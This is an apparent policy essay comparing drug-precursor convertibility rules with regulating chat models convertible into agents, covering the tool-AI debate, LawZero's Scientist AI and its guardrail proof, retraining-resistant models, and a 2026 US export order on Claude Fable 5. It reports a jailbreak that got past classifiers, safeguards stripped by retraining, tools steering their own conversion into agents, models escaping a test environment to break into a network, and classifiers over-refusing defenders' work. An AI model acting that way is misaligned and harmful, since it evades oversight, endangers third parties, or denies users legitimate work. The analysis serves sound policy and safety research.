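"Easily" and "readily" are as vague here as in gun law, but the burden of proof is reversed. ATF has to justify treating a kit as readily convertible, whereas a chemical manufacturer above the concentration limit has to persuade the DEA that its mixture is not readily convertible. A new product therefore stays regulated while its convertibility is uncertain. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to show that its chat model was hard to convert into an agent, and few could because free harnesses work with almost any model.

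The EU's Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors also uses concentration. It bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set limits, although a member state may license purchases of some of them up to a higher limit. A laboratory can measure concentration without estimating anyone's skill, so the rule is clearer than one that depends on the word "readily". Officials have to set each limit low enough that turning the weaker product into an explosive is impractical, but they make that difficult judgement only once, when they write the table of limits.

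For AI models, the equivalent of a concentration limit could be a limit on the score in a test of agent tasks. Unlike a chemical's concentration, a model's score depends on the harness and the tester's budget, so the limit would have to specify both.

### The case of cold tablets

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that Americans also used to make methamphetamine at home. Traffickers switched to it after a 1993 law tightened controls on the closely related ephedrine. Congress extended the controls to pseudoephedrine products in 1996, but shops could still sell ordinary packets of tablets from open shelves.

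The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 ended that. According to the DEA's *Import and Production Quotas for Certain List I Chemicals*, the Act limits how much a shop may sell to each customer. Shops must keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's identification and record the sale, except for single very small packets. The Act also removed an exemption for blister packs and had the DEA estimate how much of the chemical the country needs each year.

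The DEA also closed gaps further up the supply chain. Its *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (2003) had let mixtures containing pseudoephedrine or five related chemicals qualify for exemption. *Elimination of Exemptions for Chemical Mixtures* (2008) withdrew the concentration exemption for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, so even weak mixtures were regulated. *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* (2010) removed the volume thresholds below which wholesale transactions had not been regulated.

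These controls reduced home production, at least for a while. American authorities recorded about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, a count that includes dump sites and abandoned equipment. By 2007, after many states and then the federal government had restricted sales, the count had fallen to about 7,000. It rose to about 15,000 in 2010. Home producers had adopted a simpler method, and organised groups were sending many people to buy tablets, each staying under the limit.

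The effect on drug use was much smaller. The economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in 2014 that state restrictions on these medicines had cut the number of laboratories by about a third, but they found little evidence that people consumed less methamphetamine. Large producers in Mexico could supply the finished drug. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine as well, these producers switched to other starting chemicals and kept exporting.

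The controls still meant fewer home laboratories, and so fewer fires and poisoned houses. But they applied only to conversion inside the country, and buyers could get the restricted form from abroad. A country that restricted convertible chat models would have a similar problem if its residents could rent finished agents online from foreign companies.

### Tablets that resist conversion

Some drug companies tried to change the tablet rather than how shops sold it. Acura Pharmaceuticals developed Nexafed, a decongestant with polymers that hinder extraction of the active ingredient. Acura found that the newer home method could still recover the ingredient but planned to sell Nexafed anyway, according to the Pink Sheet's *Acura To Launch Nexafed PSE Despite Limits Of Extraction Resistance*. A rival, Westport Pharmaceuticals, began selling Zephrex-D in 2012 and marketed it as "meth-resistant".

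*DEA disagrees with firm's meth-resistant claims* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that the DEA sent Westport a letter in May 2013 objecting to that description. Government chemists had made methamphetamine from the tablets. Westport replied that the tablets were impractical for this purpose because only small amounts of the ingredient could be extracted.

Both could be right, because the legal test for such products did not exempt them for being "impractical" to convert. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for certain scheduled listed chemical products* allowed the DEA to release a retail product from the sales rules only if it "cannot be used" to make an illegal drug. An industrial mixture could be exempted if it was hard to convert, but a cold tablet had to be impossible to convert. In a statement printed by Type Investigations (2013), the DEA said that Zephrex-D did not meet the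 criteria and that the agency could not relax the controls. Jason Grellner, a Missouri narcotics officer, told the same outlet that a product stayed regulated if any amount could be extracted, however small the amount or impractical the extraction.

David Starkey, of the campaign group Stop Meth, Not Meds, objected that the DEA's test did not show what an ordinary home meth maker could do. He told the Oklahoma radio station KRMG that the agency had used a sophisticated government laboratory, which no such maker has, and had still obtained a yield of only half a percent. Britain's test for blank-firing guns would have avoided this argument because it specifies the converter's skill and tools.

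The DEA had some reason to be strict. People making methamphetamine at home had already adapted to earlier controls, and Acura itself had found that a formulation could resist one production method but not another. Grellner didn't expect the new tablets to turn up in home laboratories, but he thought the agency's caution was sensible. Returning a product to open shelves would also have made it available to anyone who wanted to experiment with converting it.

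However, the strict test treated a company that made conversion much harder the same as one that had done nothing, so the company had to recover its research costs from customers who only wanted to relieve congestion. Nexafed's promoters looked for other arguments. A sponsored article in Pharmacy Times (2015) claimed that pharmacies which stocked only resistant products had "substantially reduced" methamphetamine production in their communities. This was marketing, and laboratory incidents were falling nationally in those years anyway.

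The DEA could have exempted resistant tablets provisionally if the law had used the weaker words "easily" and "readily". The agency could already withdraw a medicine's exemption under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Removal of the exemption of drugs* once traffickers started diverting it, after considering how easily they could use the medicine or recover the ingredient from it. A provisional exemption rewards the maker for the protection until someone finds a way round it.

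Withdrawing the exemption would work for a tablet, because the company can stop shipping it and the remaining stock runs out, and for API access to an AI model. It wouldn't work for an open-weight model that its developer had made resistant to alteration, because copies downloaded during the exemption would remain in use after the resistance failed.

### Chemicals invented to avoid a list

Drug makers can also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one. The EU calls some of these replacements designer precursors. They are chemically similar to controlled substances and have no known legitimate use except research and innovation, and a chemist can easily create more by modifying a controlled substance. According to the European Commission, criminal networks increasingly use them to get around existing controls. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), a briefing for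 the European Parliament, also attributes the problem to listing substances one at a time.

The most recent additions show how long that takes. The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) carried out its first precursor assessments in 2025. In April 2026, EUDA (2026) announced that the Commission had responded by controlling nine chemicals, eight of them linked to four synthetic stimulants. The controls applied from September 18, after a transition period that gave lawful industry time to adapt. Traffickers could use the same period to look for a substitute that wasn't controlled.

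A government can respond by listing a whole family of chemicals at once, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has done from the start. Some of its entries describe a chemical structure with several interchangeable parts. Swapping one listed part for another doesn't avoid the listing, because every combination is on the schedule unless the treaty explicitly exempts it. But a family covers only the variations its drafters described. In 2019, states amended the annex for the first time since the convention came into force, adding three new families and a single chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

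The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China have extended their drug precursor lists to families or derivatives as well. The European Commission proposed the same for the EU in December 2025. Its new Category 3 would ban the sale, import, possession and use of designer precursors, which could be listed individually or as groups. Each group would have a list of exempt members that have a legitimate use beyond research. Researchers could handle small quantities after notifying the authorities, but anyone handling more would need a licence.

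Group listing makes the law less clear to honest sellers, who can look up a name more easily than they can work out whether a molecule belongs to a described family. The proposal therefore includes a public repository, run by the drugs agency, to help firms check whether a molecule is covered. Officials could also seize an unlisted precursor if they had reasonable grounds to think somebody intended it for illegal use.

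*EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that two European Parliament committees backed the plan on November 4, 2026, by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions. The committees also wanted to let member states temporarily restrict a dangerous new substance and to have the Commission decide within three months whether the whole EU should act. They voted to open talks with EU governments, which still had to agree on their own position.

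Variants of AI models are even easier to create than designer precursors. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can alter them slightly and publish the result under a new name, so a list of named models would soon be out of date. A legislature could instead cover every model derived from a listed one, but most altered models have lawful uses, and a group ban would need an exemption list far too long to maintain. The EU can ban families of designer precursors because their members have almost no lawful use. For the categories of chemicals that industry needs, the proposal would stop the Commission from adding whole groups unless the UN convention required it.

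### Selling API access like a chemical

Companies that sell API access could take over three duties from chemical suppliers: limiting quantities, checking customers and reporting suspicious orders.

A quantity limit needs a unit, such as the amount of text a customer processes or the money it spends. Either would be a poor way to detect a single agent. GPT-5-mini's run through SWE-bench Verified cost $18, and a threshold that low would also cover many people who only chat. Large fleets of agents are easier to detect. Running GPT-6 Astra in the Pi harness on a thousand tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4 would cost about $4,660, and a threshold near that level could identify customers able to act at scale. A threshold fixed in dollars would allow more agent activity as prices fell.

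Customers could also divide their orders, as the buyers of cold tablets did. Many American states now require pharmacies to use a shared electronic log, which can block a sale to someone who has already bought the maximum elsewhere. AI companies would need something similar to stop a customer from spreading agents across several accounts and providers. They would have to verify identities and share usage records with competitors, and ordinary customers might reasonably object to both.

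EU experience suggests checking customers through evidence that a third party has verified. The European Commission wants to keep the rule that sellers of Category 1 chemicals must confirm that a customer holds a licence, because it considers this an efficient way to judge reliability. It would drop the separate declarations that customers must sign, because they create paperwork without clearly helping anyone spot suspicious transactions. A checkbox where API customers promise not to run agents would be a similar declaration. A licence would be more informative, but an authority would first have to investigate the applicants.

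Many API customers build an app on a model and resell its answers to thousands of users. The AI company may know who owns the app but nothing about the people using it. Chemical law handles such chains by requiring every trader of a Category 1 substance to hold a licence and check the next buyer. The same rule for AI would cover many small software firms, so it would probably make sense only for customers above a high volume threshold.

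The duty to report suspicious orders is the easiest to transfer, and an AI company would usually have better evidence than a chemical supplier. The supplier sees an order and perhaps a delivery address, while the AI company sees the results of each command an agent has run and can act on them during the job. The EU proposal would extend reporting to thefts and significant disappearances. For AI companies, the equivalents would be stolen API keys and, much more seriously, stolen weights.

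The parliamentary committees would also require online marketplaces to verify that sellers are authorised before their listings go live. A website that resells access to many companies' models could have the same duty. The Commission's text adds that marketplaces should not have to monitor everything on their sites. This limit would matter even more for services that carry private conversations.

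All these duties depend on repeat purchases. A drug maker uses up the precursor and must order more for the next batch, which gives the seller another chance to notice something wrong. An agent that runs through an API likewise has to send the provider a new request at every step. Someone who downloads a model's weights never has to go back to the developer. The weights don't wear out, a single copy can run any number of agents given enough computers, and the holder can pass on perfect copies without involving the developer.

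A quantity limit wouldn't work for a downloadable model file, because there is no smaller amount of a model that would be safe to hand over. The developer could check the first person who downloads the file, but not the people who receive copies later. Those people would place no orders for the developer to report, and closing an account wouldn't stop the copies from spreading.

The closest substitute would be to supervise the hardware. The 1988 drug convention asks states to prevent the diversion of equipment as well as chemicals. Similarly, companies that rent out servers could check their customers and report unusual use. That would help with the largest open-weight models but not with smaller ones such as Qwen3.8-27B, which a well-equipped home computer can run.

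## AI systems built to resist becoming agents

Drug law exempts some mixtures because nobody can easily recover the listed chemical from them. An AI developer seeking a similar exemption would need a model that answers questions well but can't easily be turned into a competent agent by customers. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether an advanced AI system could remain a tool. A nonprofit in Montreal is now trying to build an advanced system with no goals of its own.

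### The tool AI debate

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the best-known case for tools. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was reviewing an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. He compared two sets of instructions:

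- Tool: calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, then summarise the calculation for the user.
- Agent: calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, then execute it.

Karnofsky argued that in most or all modern software, programmers can separate calculating a result from what the program does with it. He concluded that even a very advanced AI could run in "tool mode", where it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. It would have no reason to trick its user, because its instructions would not include bringing the result about.

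This comparison poses a problem for a convertibility test, because if a tool and an agent differ only in their last step, a customer can turn the tool into an agent by replacing that step. The tool already does the calculation, which is the hard part. Karnofsky mentioned that IBM's question-answering system Watson could already run either way, by listing its top answers or by competing on a television quiz show. However, he was writing about what a careful developer could choose to build, not what a customer might do with it later.

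Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that it had not clearly addressed the point about tools in writing. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to do so in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He doubted that a person's approval would add much safety once plans became hard to check. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a search through billions of sequences of moves. People might be equally unable to verify a DNA sequence that an AI proposed for a cancer-curing protein.

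Yudkowsky also disputed that software would naturally suggest actions rather than take them. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Programmers tend to keep a person involved where the person can still do something the machine can't. On this view, customers will remove the approval step from chat products as models improve.

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that a tool might bring about its own conversion into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible, and one of them is the AI, which is smart and perhaps able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The conversion might happen as a side effect of a complicated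 plan, or because the user consulted the tool constantly and always followed its advice.

A commenter replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. But a tool can suggest a plan that makes it an agent and then stop as instructed. Armstrong himself said the argument certainly held in a toy example, but working out how far it applied to the real world would be a much longer project.

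His argument depends on a tool that searches across all possible plans, including plans about itself, and a user who carries out the plan it finds. A milder version of this probably happens already when a chat model tells a user how to set up a harness. The user still decides whether to follow the instructions, so the law could treat the user as the converter.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will choose agents because agents are more useful and learn better. This is a different argument because it doesn't depend on what a tool would suggest.

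The argument from usefulness is partly about speed. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process. As the machine improves, the person also starts to make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

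The argument from learning is that a system that can choose its own data needs less of it. Suppose a model has to find a cut-off point on a scale from 0 to 1, to within a thousandth. With examples picked at random, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose each example, it can repeatedly test the midpoint and discard half the range. It then needs only about ten examples, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, along with the Go program AlphaGo, which learned to play at a professional level from records of human games but became superhuman by playing against itself. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should match any tool.

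This second argument defines action very broadly. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on some parts of its input, which every modern chat model has. A legislature would not call a model an agent for giving some words more weight than others. AlphaGo also shows that a system can act during training and still be sold as an adviser that only recommends moves. If Gwern is right, though, the best tools will be systems that learned by acting and that their developers later restricted to giving advice, and these are the easiest tools to convert into agents.

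Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win in the market despite the benefits of agency. In programming, at least, the market has favoured agents, as the growth in spending on AI coding applications shows. Gwern allowed that regulation might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. An exemption for tools would be one way to counter that pressure, because it would give developers a reason to sell something that the market otherwise undervalues.

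### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world rather than act in it. Scientists could use it to speed up research, including research on how to build more advanced AI safely, and companies could use it to check what an agent is about to do. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is now working on it.

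Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply learns to match its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its maker counts one category double.
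- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

An entity is an agent to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars, so removing any one should make it much less dangerous. LawZero wants to keep intelligence and limit the other two.

A harness can supply the two missing pillars by connecting a model to a command line or an email account and giving it a task. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only to predict human text "can easily be given goal-directedness" in this way, because people with goals wrote the text it imitates. A short program may therefore be enough to give a base product that lacks two pillars all three.

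The Scientist AI is more than a language model with its tools taken away, however. LawZero's plan has three stages:

1. Software labels the training data. It records a measurement or a mathematical proof as a fact, but records most text as a claim that somebody made. A thousand web pages stating that the Earth is flat then teach the system about the people who wrote them, without teaching it that the Earth is flat.
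2. A network, the predictor, learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. A second component suggests possible explanations, and the predictor judges how plausible each part of them is.
3. A harness decides what to do with the predictor's answer, and may withhold it.

During the second stage, developers must never adjust the predictor because of what its answers cause. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. Without it, a system that forecast share prices might learn to give gloomy forecasts because they make people sell and so come true. LawZero's training can teach the predictor how investors would respond to a forecast, but can't reward it for provoking that response. If developers later observe what a forecast caused, they can use that only as data for training a future version.

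The harness contains a guardrail, which compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. In a hypothetical case where the predictor estimates the risk at 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise from about −4.60 to −3.89, a difference of about 0.70. The guardrail would withhold the answer if its limit were 0.5 but release it if the limit were 1.

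### What the safety proof covers

The fullest argument for this design is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. Their main theorem is short:

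- probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper sorts all the predictors that could exist before training into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If no band contained more than one dangerous predictor in a million, and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

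The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average across all the bands can't be higher. How low that limit is depends on *C* and *R*, and the paper argues that both are small but doesn't prove it.

Bengio and colleagues' case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that all served the same end. For example, a harm might require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If only 1% of predictors would make each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A network's mistakes are often not independent, because they have a common cause. A predictor that misjudges one manipulative message may misjudge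 thousands like it.

The case for a small *C* is that training contains no signal about consequences, so nothing in it favours dangerous predictors. That is plausible if developers exclude every such signal, but the paper says their exclusion is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour. It also says that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low, but couldn't by themselves show that it is right.

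The argument further assumes that the labelling works, although the paper specifies only what the labelling should achieve and gives no finished algorithm. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor towards harm. The guardrail must keep the total risk acceptable over a long series of answers, since many individually harmless answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, so a company couldn't build it by adapting the chat model it already sells.

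The theorem's limits matter more for a convertibility test. The theorem covers the danger that a predictor develops hidden goals, but not misuse by people, unintentional mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes such agentic extensions as a direction of LawZero's current research.

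### The classifier that plays chess

Critics have objected that the line between a predictor and an agent is less sharp than LawZero suggests. Suppose someone trains a network only to rate chess moves. On LawZero's account, this classifier has no preference about who wins. Then someone else writes a few lines of code that list the legal moves and play the one the network rates highest. The combination plays chess, perhaps very well, although nobody has changed the network.

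LawZero has a good reply, at least about hidden goals. The classifier's ratings don't depend on how people use them. If the code always played the lowest-rated move, the classifier would keep rating moves accurately and lose every game. A system trained to win however its outputs were used might learn to reverse its ratings so that the code played good moves. People have more reason to fear a system like that, because it could adapt to their attempts to control it.

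But a predictor can be free of hidden goals and still be easy to place in an agent. If its assumptions hold, LawZero's argument shows that the predictor has no hidden goals. It doesn't show how hard the predictor is to convert, which is what an exemption would have to depend on. A legislature that restricted agents because they might deceive their owners could reasonably exempt the Scientist AI, but one concerned about the speed of agents, or about harmless actions that combine into harmful ones, would find that the chess player has those properties too.

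The same few lines of code would work outside chess. A free language model could suggest several commands, the Scientist AI could estimate how likely each was to complete the task, and a harness could run the one with the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system may be agentic even if its predictor is not. They also argue that people could in principle use the predictor as an ordinary language model by asking how likely each possible next word is. They see this as an advantage because it suggests that the design keeps all the expressive power of existing models. It also suggests that the predictor could run in an ordinary harness, which is relevant to regulators.

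An agent made this way might be slow, since each word could take a great many queries. It might also be clumsy, because the Scientist AI would never practise acting, which is how today's models became good agents. It might still learn a good deal from the records of tool use in its training data. A regulator would have to build such an agent and test it. The fairest measure might be how much better a freely available agent performs with access to the predictor than without it.

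That measure raises its own difficulty, because LawZero wants people to place the Scientist AI inside agents as a guardrail that would estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the risky ones. An agent that avoids serious mistakes may well complete more tasks, so a law that covered every model capable of improving an agent could restrict a safety device. The law would need to distinguish a predictor that can only veto actions from one that helps to choose them. That distinction depends on the harness, which a customer can rewrite.

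Fornasiere and colleagues do not expect the design alone to prevent misuse, and they say access will need to be restricted. They are optimistic that two restrictions might be enough for a public service. First, users could ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would proceed in the user's position. Second, another copy of the system could filter out forbidden or harmful questions.

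These restrictions would make conversion harder. A customer could no longer ask which command a skilled programmer would type next, although they might still ask whether a particular command would fix a fault. But the guardrail and the filters, like the lock on a chat program, would give no protection once somebody had downloaded the weights. At most, regulators could exempt the Scientist AI when it is offered as a service, on condition that the service is supervised.

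### Models that resist retraining

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on supervision to prevent conversion, so any resistance has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried training a finished model so that later retraining fails to restore what they removed, and they have tried keeping the unwanted knowledge out from the start. Both methods mostly target knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons.

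Safeguards added to a finished model have a poor record. In work presented in 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two methods whose developers had reported strong resistance to retraining. Small changes in how they retrained the models were enough to defeat the methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the safeguards on open-weight models as easier to remove than those on models that stay with their developers.

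Leaving knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported that they had trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could resist. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

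Filtering requires developers to find all the relevant text first. A method that Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues published in December 2025 is less sensitive to mistakes. It directs knowledge of a chosen subject into a particular set of weights during training, and developers then delete those weights. In tests on small models, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as after an earlier removal method.

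None of these researchers tried to remove a model's ability to act. A model that lacks knowledge of one branch of biology can still read an error message, write a command and try again. Filtering did not damage the model's other abilities, which the researchers rightly counted as a success, so the filtered model should be about as good an agent as an unfiltered one for most purposes.

Conversion into an agent may undo part of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A chat model without internet access would still lack the information, but a harness could let it look the information up. A regulator who tested only the chat model would overestimate the safeguard.

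Most people who convert a tool into an agent don't need to retrain the model, because adding a harness is enough. Resistance to retraining would therefore matter only if the model was a poor agent to begin with and they had to train it to be a better one.

A developer could try to build a model that resists becoming an agent by leaving out training on agent tasks, and perhaps records of people using computers step by step. The developer would then have to make the model resist retraining on successful runs, which someone converting the model could collect from any good agent. But the ability to act as an agent is much harder to isolate than knowledge of one subject, and filtering out every text that teaches it would also remove much of the programming help that chat users want.

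Some exemptions could still be worthwhile. A legislature concerned about agents that assist with biological weapons, for example, could give credit for filtering if it tested the model with a search tool attached. To earn an exemption covering agents in general, a developer would have to show that its model remained incompetent as an agent after a determined customer had tried several harnesses and some retraining. A small model that only translates menus or sorts photographs could probably pass. A general chat model that passed would probably be a much worse programming assistant than its competitors, so its developer would need customers who valued the exemption more than programming ability.

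## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted an AI model, apparently because it feared users might remove the model's safeguards. That is different from converting a tool into an agent, but the order is the closest thing so far to a finding that an AI model was too easy to convert. No official called this a convertibility test, and the Commerce Department published no test of any kind.

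Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was for the general public. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block anything that looks like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

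Fable was therefore the base product, and Mythos was roughly the restricted form. The conversion was a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Like adding a harness, a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and takes little effort to repeat.

### Eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Its main demand was that Anthropic get a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

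The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown showed how much control a provider keeps over a model it sells through an API.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, though Fable remained unavailable. He dropped Mythos's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

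Mythos came back before Fable, although it is the more dangerous product. Its safety depends on Anthropic knowing its customers, much as European sellers of the most sensitive drug precursors may supply only licensed buyers. Fable is open to anyone, so it relies on its safeguards, which the government doubted.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

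### What Anthropic agreed to

The June 30 letter lists three commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It promised to give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the government could test both before release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

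The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators described how such refusals can hurt defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The senators wrote that the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because the leading American models refused too much of the work.

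Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The DEA's regulations, by contrast, state what the agency must consider before it withdraws a medicine's exemption.

The arrangement also fits poorly with the administration's stated policy. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path. A developer could reasonably conclude that the scheme was not really voluntary.

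### A letter to one company

The government publishes most export controls in a list. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the government tells a single company that it needs a licence for exports that previously required none. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment, and the government does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

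The main argument for "is informed" letters is speed, because a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon and an ordinary rule takes months. The letters also go through fewer checks. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off and that this one had not gone through an interagency review.

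According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the department impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies, including by informing a person that a licence is required. However, the text on GovInfo applies this power to technology that the government has already identified through a separate process, which includes public comment and requires officials to consider whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. In a letter released by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had complied with the Act's notice and interagency requirements.

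The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick named China and Russia, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear some factual basis, but says using the provision against every foreigner is unprecedented.

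*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the department might defend that breadth as a precaution, since any foreign user might obtain dangerous output if Fable's safeguards did not work. Neither provision mentions convertibility, so it enters the legal argument only as a reason to think the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Other developers could not tell from the law how easy it must be to get round a model's safeguards before the government steps in.

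### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The government also had to treat something as the exported item. Rozenshtein considers the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to the models' weights, but these never left Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights would have affected only the company's foreign researchers, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic might have needed some of those researchers to repair the safeguards.

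Outputs fit less naturally under the regulations, which define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Instructions for building attack software might qualify, but most of what a chat model writes would not. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify any item for which the models were required.

The order restricted access to the models. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this history.

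On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power Lutnick used. That inference is fair but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already has. The sponsors of a Senate version said only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Their version also concerns cloud infrastructure, a term that the think tank IAPS considers too narrowly defined in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. That version might cover rented chips and still leave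 access to a model in doubt.

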